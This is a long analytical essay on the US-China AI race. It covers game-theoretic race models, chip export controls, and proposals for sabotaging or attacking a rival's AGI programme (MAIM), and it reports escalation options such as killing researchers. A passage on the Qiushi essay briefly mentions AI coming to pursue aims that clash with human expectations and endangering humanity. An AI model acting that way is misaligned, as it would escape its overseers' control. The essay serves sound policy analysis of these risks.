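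The result depends on the assumption that a government can regard a catastrophe as far worse than defeat. Armstrong and colleagues excluded this possibility by limiting how much worse a disaster could be than a rival's victory, which they treated as at most as bad as a disaster. If leaders took human extinction seriously, they would presumably set C far above 9, and the race would stop. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and government actions such as the 2023 US executive order on AI safety. This evidence is fairly weak, because President Trump revoked the order in 2025 and a poll of voters is a poor guide to what a president would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

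Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Tan assumes that the race is already under way, that the winner gets almost everything, and that a failed AGI would ruin both sides equally. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of ruin (not the lead from the earlier formula) and I the cost of deploying it. If the loser gets nothing from a safe AGI, then:

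- The state that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The state that waits expects −(1 − π)D.

The loss from ruin appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however bad ruin would be.

For example, suppose AGI is worth 5 to the state that deploys it first, costs 1 to deploy, and has a 10% chance of causing a ruin in which each state loses 100. The state that deploys first can expect −6.5, and the one that waits can expect −10. A rational state would deploy, although both would be better off if nobody did. Tan calls the range of AGI values where this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from about 1.1 to 12.2, and it widens as the loss from ruin grows.

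Rivals who distrust each other's safety standards have an even stronger reason to hurry. If a state thinks its own AGI would be 90% safe and its rival's only 80%, deploying first seems to cut the world's risk of ruin from 20% to 10%. The worse ruin would be, the larger this "saviour premium" becomes. Both states can reason this way, though at least one must be wrong. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race by itself and might speed it up.

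Tan's argument depends mainly on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan compares going first with going second and leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. In the 5% game above, the harm from a catastrophe likewise cancels out if the rival races, but it affects the choice if the rival pauses. If a second racer adds to the danger, the harm affects the choice in both cases. Tan's argument therefore explains well why a race is hard to stop once each side is sure that the other will continue, but it does not show that fear of a catastrophe could never prevent the race or end it by agreement.

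The other important assumption is that the winner takes all. If the loser received half the value of a safe AGI, there would be no reason to deploy first. A smaller share would help somewhat, but in the example the loser would have to receive about 48% before the winner waited as long as would be best for both states together.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a long paper about the economy, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) briefly model the race. They define a state's security as its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. If the coefficient is 1, only the gap between the two capabilities matters. They also assume that making AI safer slows it down, and conclude that both states will cut safety to the lowest workable level.

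Suppose cutting safety raises a state's capability from 10 to 12, and the coefficient is 1. If one state cuts, it gains a lead of 2. If both cut, the gap stays at zero and both have less safe AI. The formula leaves out the harm from a catastrophe, so a state would gain 2 by cutting safety even if the coefficient were zero. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on rivalry. Catalini and colleagues justify the omission by saying that the danger of being dominated is immediate, while the danger of misaligned AI lies in the future. The conclusion follows easily if governments do ignore the later danger, but we can't learn from the model whether they will.

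### Kreps and Brundage on speed

In all these models, slowing down is the safer choice. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, questions this in her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when no state knows how far its rivals have got or what they intend. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, states would spend less time in this uncertainty if AGI came sooner and more openly.

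She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it as "cognitive infrastructure" to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to its economy. Even if rivals ran their own systems, similar forecasts could make them less likely to misread each other. For this to work, governments would need to see signs of each other's progress, such as test results and the amount of compute in use, though not the models themselves.

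Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that the speed of the competition is itself the danger. Companies used to hold back some new models for many months, but by 2025 they were typically reporting days or weeks of outside testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage expects states to behave similarly and to have too little time to prepare for crises. Cold War rivals took years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence, whereas AI could change the military situation within weeks or months.

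Kreps has a point about duration. Suppose that each year of uncertainty carries a 2% chance of a war caused by misjudgement. The chance of such a war is 33% over 20 years but about 10% over five. Faster progress that shortened the period from 20 years to five would therefore reduce the danger, unless it made each year almost four times as risky.

It might well do that, because information becomes misleading sooner. At the pace METR found for software tasks, a government whose intelligence is six months old would underestimate its rival by a factor of about three. Faster progress also leaves less time to check a worrying report before acting on it.

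Kreps's argument depends much more on openness than on speed, and a race tends to reduce openness. She concedes that a state could be at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress while its rival hides its own, and that China might prefer secrecy. She suggests small, verifiable steps instead of full disclosure. The volume's editors ask whether competition would make such openness less likely even after AGI arrives. AGI may also have no clear moment of arrival, so governments could remain uncertain about each other's AI long after it became extremely capable.

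Brundage's argument seems stronger for the kind of race companies are running now. Kreps's case would be stronger if governments could first agree on what to reveal, but that information would also make it easier to agree on a slower pace. Her warning still matters for anyone who proposes a slowdown, because a pause during which both sides hid their work could leave them more frightened of each other than before.

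### Companies, elections and mistaken beliefs

Most models of states treat each one as a single player that controls its own speed. In practice, a government that promised to pause would have to make every leading company in the country comply. If there are five such companies and each has an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do so is only 77%, well below the 93% confidence that a rival would need in the 5% game. The companies also compete with each other, so some of the pressure to cut corners would remain even without a foreign rival.

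Domestic politics can also change what a government wants. Roussel and colleagues note that a party facing an election every four years may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run. A president might enjoy the benefits of an AI boom while in office and expect any catastrophe to happen under a successor. If the president counts only a fifth of the loss from a catastrophe, 20 instead of 100, a joint pause is stable only when the risk is above about 17%, rather than 4.5%. Politics could also push the other way if frightened voters punished leaders who refused to slow down.

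Governments also act on beliefs that may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and so to underestimate the danger of losing control of it. A government that believes the risk of catastrophe is 1% will race. Its rival may correctly put the risk at 5% and prefer a joint pause, but once it sees the first government racing, its best choice is to race too.

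The two governments may also be wrong about each other. *Against racing to AGI* points out that there is no urgent need to race unless someone else is racing or is likely to. At a risk of 5%, two states that would rather pause will both race if each believes the other has already started, and each will then see its rival's programme as proof that it was right.

Overconfidence could prevent even an enforceable agreement. Suppose each government believes it is ahead and has a 75% chance of winning. At a 1% risk of catastrophe, each expects about 5.2 from a race, slightly more than the 5 it would get from a joint pause. Both would then turn down the pause, even with a guarantee that the other side would keep to it.

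## How far the United States and China are in fact racing

Models of an AI race assume two states that each want to build AGI first. Statements by the US and Chinese governments are some evidence of whether the two countries fit that description, but what the governments and their companies spend money on is usually better evidence.

### What Washington wants

Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project was a secret government effort to build the atomic bomb, but the leading American AI models still come from private companies that compete for customers.

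President Trump has adopted the aim of winning, though not that method. Soon after returning to office he signed an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (quoted in *The Real AI Race*, Foreign Affairs). On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way (*Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, ABC News, 2026). He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Nine days later he promised the United Nations that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). In November, after meeting Xi Jinping, he softened his tone and spoke of "joint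 guardrails".

It is less clear what Trump thinks the race is for. Many of President Biden's officials believed that AGI could arrive soon and suddenly and give its first owner lasting dominance, so they set out to keep China from getting there first. Trump's advisers are divided. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, one of them, Sriram Krishnan, has dismissed the idea that AGI will arrive soon as a harmful distraction that events have all but disproved. David Sacks, as Trump's AI czar, said that winning meant 80% of the world using American chips and software, which suggests that he did not expect AGI to settle the balance of power.

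American spending on AI is overwhelmingly private. Private investment was $285.9 billion, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global (2026). The Pentagon's AI budget request for 2024 was $1.8 billion, well under 1% of that. The figures cover different years and the Pentagon is only part of the government, but no plausible correction would make this look like a state programme. The government has mainly contributed by removing obstacles for companies. In his 2025 action plan, whose first line declares a race for global dominance, Trump promises fewer rules, faster approval of data centres and more government purchases of AI.

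### Who gains from the story of a race

AI companies have used fear of China to ask for money, contracts and lighter regulation. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, traces the practice to 2017, when Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese firms pull ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a California bill on safety testing, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

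A claim can be true even if a company profits from it. The companies also want different policies. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, but its chief executive has also asked the whole industry to slow down, which suggests that he doesn't care only about winning. The lobbying therefore doesn't show that there is no competition, though it does give officials a reason to distrust what people with a financial interest tell them about China.

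### What Beijing wants

American fears of losing an AI race began with a 2017 Chinese plan that set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Chinese plans since then have mostly been about applying the technology. The "AI+" plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the wording is cautious. The usual Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a technology with many uses rather than a machine that overtakes humanity. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

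A government could publish an unremarkable plan and run a secret programme behind it, but the computers would be harder to hide. A state-led rush to AGI would probably require Beijing to gather the country's scarce chips in a few places, and Transformer's article finds no concerted move to do so. Chips and talent are scattered among many firms. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American companies at the frontier with dozens of Chinese developers, including a food-delivery company and a smartphone maker. Many of these developers also publish their model weights, which is a sensible way to win users but would be strange for Beijing to allow if it thought the next model might give its owner world dominance.

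Funding figures support the same conclusion. Zhipu, one of China's best-known AI developers, had raised about $2 billion by May 2026, including its stock market listing. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines because of both Beijing's priorities and the constraints on the industry. If China spends less on frontier models because it wants other things, the race is largely an American idea, but if the reason is that it can't get the chips, it might race as soon as it could.

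The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that their companies want AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese firms now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. There is also less agreement in China about how to build AGI. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, which suggests that ever-larger language models are unlikely to lead to it.

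On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay about the danger of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI might come to pursue aims that clash with what people expect of it and put humanity's survival at risk. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom jacquesthibs cites, said that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject. The essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. It does show that the idea has reached the party's most official pages, which could lead to caution or to a wish to get there first. Beijing has also dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, writes Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

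### How far apart the models are

Measurements of the gap in 2026 range from almost nothing to very large.

| When in 2026 | Who measured | Lead of the best US model |
|---|---|---|
| January | Artificial Analysis | 4 points |
| March | Stanford AI Index | 2.7% |
| May | Bloomberg Intelligence | about 9% |
| After DeepSeek's September release | Bloomberg Intelligence | about 3% |
| 8 December | Artificial Analysis | 18 points |

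The Stanford and Bloomberg figures appear in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, and the two from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from a Chinese business site. On 8 December the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and came twelfth. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. As recently as July a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had ranked third in the world on the same firm's index, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

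Part of the change comes from the test. Artificial Analysis now gives 60% of the weight to private questions that developers cannot train for, and 55% to complex tasks for AI agents, where Chinese models are weaker. Yu Xiaohui, the former president of a Chinese government research academy, told *China Daily* that Chinese models match foreign ones in basic abilities but lag in demanding reasoning and tool use. The rest of the change is real. In little more than a month, the top American score rose by seven points and the top Chinese score by one, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. Chinese models have also lost much of their price advantage. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at an average cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

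Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so a lag in months is more useful. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts the gap since DeepSeek's breakthrough at two to three months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months. At the pace METR measured in November, a two-month lead means that the leader's models can finish software tasks about one and a half times as long as the follower's can, and a nine-month lead means tasks nearly six times as long.

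All of these comparisons use released models. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with models they had not released, so the best American systems are probably further ahead than the comparisons show, unless Chinese companies also have unreleased models of similar strength.

### How far apart they are in computing power

The national shares given earlier, 75% of the world's AI computing clusters for the United States and 15% for China, date from May 2025. According to a newer comparison by Huxiu, one leading American lab has the equivalent of 1.8 million B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, which is more than 36 times what DeepSeek has. DeepSeek would therefore have the equivalent of fewer than 50,000.

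DeepSeek is only one of China's many developers, and a small one next to Alibaba or ByteDance, so the ratio is a poor measure of the gap between the two countries. The way each country divides its chips among companies also matters. Suppose three American companies shared the 75% equally and ten Chinese companies did the same with the 15%. Each American company would have 25% of the world's total and each Chinese company 1.5%, so a fivefold national lead would become a lead of almost 17 to one for any single training run. Beijing could remove most of that lead by pooling the country's chips, so a move to centralise them would be a telling sign that it was racing.

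### How the chip controls work

The United States uses export controls to keep this advantage. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. A company with fewer chips has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. The controls matter more as AI takes over AI research, because agents running on chips then do the work of research staff. Huxiu reports that each OpenAI researcher now uses about 5.7 workdays of AI agents' time per day, up from half a day. A rival without enough chips can't run that many agents, even if it knows exactly how they work.

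A Chinese company that wants computing power can try to buy chips, have them made or rent them abroad, and the controls treat each route differently.

Exporters need a US licence to sell advanced chips to China. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has loosened this limit several times and now allows Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. When Trump announced that permission in December 2025, he left out Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so the H200 became the most advanced chip Nvidia could sell there.

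If the company designs its own chip, it needs a factory to make it. BIS requires chip factories to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is intended for a data centre, and therefore restricted, unless the designer or the factory can show otherwise. This rule and the limits on chipmaking machines are meant to stop China from replacing the chips it can't buy.

Renting was the weak point. A company in Beijing could train a model on American chips in Malaysia without a single chip entering China. BIS moved to close this gap with a rule that it filed on 16 November 2026 and put into force three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main changes:

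- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Data centres that work together as one count together.
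- Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. Customers with American headquarters are exempt.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip isn't restricted.

The limit leaves room for an ordinary business customer but not for a company trying to train a leading model. The rule also formally abolished most of a Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing that the Trump administration had refused to enforce. BIS (2026) acknowledged that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen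 that happen before.

### Whether the controls work

The controls have probably slowed China down, though nobody can say by how much. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of RAND attribute part of the American lead to them. Chinese experts also describe problems with chips. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, lists high-end chips among the areas where China still has to catch up. Yu says that developers lose time adapting their models to domestic chips that run on different software.

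The size of the gap is a poor measure of what the controls achieve, because too much else affects it. Chinese models came close to the American ones in early 2026, after more than three years of controls, then fell behind in the autumn, when H200 sales were already legal. American companies have far more money to spend, and they have been trying to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. The controls may also act slowly, as old chips wear out and new models need more chips. This would fit the timing, but several other explanations would too.

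There is also some evidence that Chinese companies are adapting. In June the delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month it was one of the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This popularity doesn't prove that LongCat is highly capable, since cheap models also attract users, but LongCat does show that a Chinese company can build a useful large model without Nvidia chips. Sacks feared this outcome, and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to have a strong reason to make its own.

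Another objection is that the controls make the rivalry worse. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that Washington's winner-takes-all approach to AI raises the risk of conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan. The objection has some force, because the stated purpose of the controls is to deny China something it considers vital for its economy. In the terms of the race models, the controls lengthen the lead but also increase enmity, and the two effects can cancel out. Supporters can answer that China cannot race very fast without chips, however angry it is. This holds only while China cannot make enough good chips itself, and the resentment may last much longer.

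### One race, several or none

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, calls the race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He says the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They add that neither side shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that a government determined to win would not keep loosening its own chip controls.

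Other critics object to the metaphor of a race. An article in Lawfare points out that the space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but AI has no such endpoint. A writer quoted by the Lowy Institute worries that a country fixated on the best model could neglect power stations and factories, and that China might then do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck. This criticism is right about AI in general, but it would fail if an intelligence explosion created a decisive advantage, which would be a finish line of sorts.

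Those who believe the two countries are racing answer that China's present aims are a weak guarantee of its future ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI and then commit fully to it. The *Qiushi* essay and the talk of self-training models could be early signs of that. China already has the companies, the engineers and much of the electricity it would need, so it could change course much faster than the United States could respond. But this argument is about what China might do, and it offers little evidence that China is racing now.

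Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, avoid much of the dispute by dividing the competition into five races:

1. To invent. The United States has a narrow lead in the most advanced models.
2. To bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. American procurement is slow, while China obliges civilian companies to work with its military.
3. To spread AI through the economy. American firms are strong in software, but China installs more industrial robots than any other country and runs some factories without workers.
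4. To supply the rest of the world. American companies concentrate on rich countries, which leaves poorer ones to Chinese firms with cheap, "good enough" systems.
5. To the bottom, in which both sides cut corners on safety. Kahl and Mitre want the two governments to stay out of this one, through narrow cooperation such as sharing information on AI accidents.

On this view both countries are competing hard, but mostly in different races. American companies put the most money into the first race, while Chinese policy is mainly about the third. This also explains why American policy looks inconsistent. Selling advanced chips abroad helps in the fourth race but may hurt in the first. Sacks could therefore cite "the AI race" as a reason to export chips to the Gulf, while Anthropic cited it as a reason to keep chips from China.

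The evidence supports the view that American companies are in a fierce commercial race, which their government encourages, and that the United States and China are in a broader economic and military competition. It does not show that the two governments are racing each other to build superintelligence.

### How belief in a race can start one

In the race models, a false belief that a rival is racing can lead the rival to start racing. Beijing might take American haste and the chip controls as a sign that Washington expects AI to bring dominance, and respond by starting the state-led programme that Washington wrongly thought it already had. Rendall and colleagues fear that China will feel compelled to race if the American story is widely accepted. Beijing would not need to be fully convinced, since in the earlier game with a 5% risk of catastrophe, a doubt of one in ten was enough to start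 a race that neither state wanted.

Talk of a race also weakens the people who might prevent one. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when Trump's action plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. Something similar happens in Washington. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

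Each government can avoid the trap without knowing the other's intentions, but it has to notice evidence that doesn't fit the story of a race. That can be difficult when the signals conflict. *Qiushi* published its warning about human survival on the same day that the Commerce Department filed its rule on rented chips. An American official could have taken the essay as an opening for talks, while a Chinese official arguing for caution would have had to explain the rule.

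## Attacks and sabotage against a rival's AGI programme

A government that fears losing the race to AGI can try to speed up its own programme or stop the leader's. A *preventive attack* is one made now to keep a rival from becoming stronger later. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND calls it the route to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. He uses the term to cover a missile strike on a data centre, hacking a training run, cutting off the electricity or assassinating researchers.

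### The commitment problem

War destroys wealth and lives, so two governments that can roughly predict how a war would end should prefer to agree on a similar outcome without fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why they sometimes fight anyway. One of its answers is the *commitment problem*, which arises because a state cannot bind itself not to use greater power later, as no court or police force will hold it to its promises. A rival that expects to be much weaker in a few years may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that this problem lies behind many kinds of war, and that the danger comes from large, fast shifts in power.

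Suppose two states contest something that yields a benefit every year, such as influence over a region, and the winner of a war would take all of it permanently. The rising state would win a war now with probability p, and a war next year with the higher probability p'. Both states value next year's benefit at d times this year's. A war does damage cD to the declining state and cR to the rising state, where 1 equals the full benefit for one year.

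The declining state has two options:

- If it attacks now, it expects (1 − p)/(1 − d) − cD.
- If it waits, it can get at most the whole benefit this year, plus whatever its stronger rival leaves it from next year on. The rival could then get p'/(1 − d) − cR by fighting and will not settle for less, so the declining state can keep at most (1 − p')/(1 − d) + cR, which it multiplies by d because it comes a year later.

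Attacking is better even than the best possible deal when

d·p' − p > (1 − d)(cD + d·cR).

The left side is how much the declining state loses by waiting, and the right side is how much the two states save by not fighting.

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war goes from 0.5 to 0.9 in a year, and d is 0.9, which makes the whole future worth ten years of the stake. The left side of the inequality is then 0.31. If war costs each state one year of the stake, the right side is 0.19, so the declining state attacks. It expects 4 years' worth of benefit from war and at most 2.8 from waiting. If war costs each state five years of the stake, the right side is 0.95 and the declining state does not attack. With these numbers, it attacks only if war costs each state less than about 1.6 years of the stake.

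In the first case, both sides would be better off without a war, because each expects 4 from fighting and would get 5 from a permanent equal split. The rising state would sign such a deal today. But its rival knows that the rising state could get 8 by fighting next year, and so would break the deal then.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the same shift took ten years, with the rising state's chances improving by four percentage points a year, the left side would be negative every year, and the declining state would not attack however little war would harm it. The rising state could compensate it for each small loss as it happened.

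### Whether AGI fits the model

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war, and judged war unlikely in absolute terms. They kept that conclusion in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The risk depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

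The most dangerous feature of AGI appears to be the shift in power that states expect from it. A state that believed in an intelligence explosion might expect its position to collapse within a year or two, as in the example. If AI instead spreads slowly through armies and economies, the trailing state loses ground gradually and has time to catch up. The risk of attack depends on which outcome leaders expect. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, notes in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that explaining the power of AGI to policymakers may therefore make them more likely to attack.

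The other conditions fit less well. The model assumes that a war settles the contest for good, but bombing a data centre would leave the rival's engineers, money and knowledge in place. Because both China and the United States have nuclear weapons, an open attack by either on the other could also bring the attacker losses far greater than the value of 1.6 years of anything they are competing for. Covert sabotage would bring much smaller losses, so the model suggests that states will be most tempted by it.

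China also might not want to sabotage American AI. Mueller points out that Beijing might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to use faster than the Americans. In that case, destroying the research would be counterproductive. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

Burdette and Demelash found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and may have better weapons and less fear of retaliation, while a state that is behind has to risk war on the basis of a forecast. The United States could therefore as easily be the attacker as the target. At least one American policy analyst has recommended that Washington consider striking Chinese data centres if China came close to AGI first.

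The leader might be able to solve the commitment problem by making itself trustworthy. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a tight constraint. China would also need a way to verify that the AI had the rule and that nobody could remove it.

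### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have attacked rivals' weapons programmes before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The Stuxnet malware broke Iranian centrifuges, and assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and was fighting Iran again by March 2026.

None of these targets had nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's programme before its first nuclear test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the idea in 1969, when China had a small arsenal. Neither government went ahead. These precedents suggest that an attack on a weak state's AI programme is quite possible, but give little reason to expect an open attack between the United States and China.

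The attacks also had mixed results. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, but Iraq started a larger and more secret programme after the Israeli strike in 1981. Historians still argue about whether that strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of frontier AI.

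An AI programme is easier to find than a secret centrifuge hall, because its data centres are huge and give off a lot of heat, but it is harder to destroy completely. Iran's nuclear programme had a handful of key sites, while the American AI industry has several large companies with data centres in many places. A copy of a model's weights also fits on a few disks.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the one point in the AI supply chain that an attacker could hit without touching American or Chinese soil. A Chinese blockade could cut off the island's chip exports, and American companies would lose more than Chinese ones, which already have trouble getting the best chips. If China's leaders expected to lose the race, they could see a blockade as a way to slow the United States down.

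A Chinese attack on Taiwan would be a crude way to sabotage the American AGI programme. Chips already installed would keep running, so the American lead in computing power would stop growing but would not disappear. China would risk war with the United States and badly damage its own economy. It also could not count on capturing Taiwan's chip factories in working order, since they depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers.

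AGI could also affect the timing of a war that Beijing was considering for other reasons. If Chinese leaders expected American AGI to make Taiwan impossible to take later, they would face a classic commitment problem, with their chance of taking the island shrinking every year. This seems a more plausible way for AGI to contribute to a war over Taiwan than a wish to destroy chip factories, because Beijing already wants the island. Chinese leaders would still have to believe that AGI is close and that it will favour the defender.

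A war over Taiwan would also put data centres at risk, even if it had nothing to do with AI. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces. Delaney adds that strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish once the fighting had started. Data centres are already targets in war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

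### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think this could help keep the peace, because a government has little reason to seek a monopoly on superintelligence if it knows that its rivals will wreck any project that comes close. They also claim that MAIM already describes the AI powers' situation, because leading projects are easy to spy on and disrupt.

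The sabotage would start small and get worse if the target carried on:

1. Spies watch the project and find its weak points.
2. Hackers or insiders covertly spoil a training run or damage equipment.
3. The attacker moves to open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's power supply.
4. Missiles or drones hit the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

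The early steps show that the attacker is serious and give the target a chance to back down. Delaney's own list of possible attacks includes hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, killing leading researchers, and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to burn out electronics across the country. Delaney considers each less likely than the milder attacks before it on the list.

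To make this arrangement safer, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss in advance which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond, so that nobody mistakes a first cyberattack for the start of a general war. They want companies to build data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people, and not to fortify them heavily. They also want each side to let the other check what its data centres are doing, so that nobody bombs one that only runs a consumer chatbot.

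The name recalls *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. The two work quite differently:

| | Nuclear destruction (MAD) | AI sabotage (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
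| What the target loses | Its cities | At first, only its AI project |
| What keeps it stable | Weapons that survive an attack | Data centres that remain exposed to attack |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who did the damage. They also say it has to achieve less than MAD, since it only has to prevent a dangerous bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

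Attacking or sabotaging a rival's AGI programme is more like the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme than like mutual assured destruction (MAD). This comparison is less comforting, because the campaign against Iran included years of sabotage and still led to open war.

### Whether a rival could see the danger in time

Sabotage can only prevent a monopoly if governments notice a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often will not. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which satellite images don't show. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less computing power than they expected. Research is also spread over many companies and sites, and a government that feared sabotage would have reason to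 hide its progress or lie about it.

A government that misjudges a rival's programme could miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. If it sees China stockpiling chips, for example, it may suspect a bid for superintelligence when the chips are for an ordinary cloud service.

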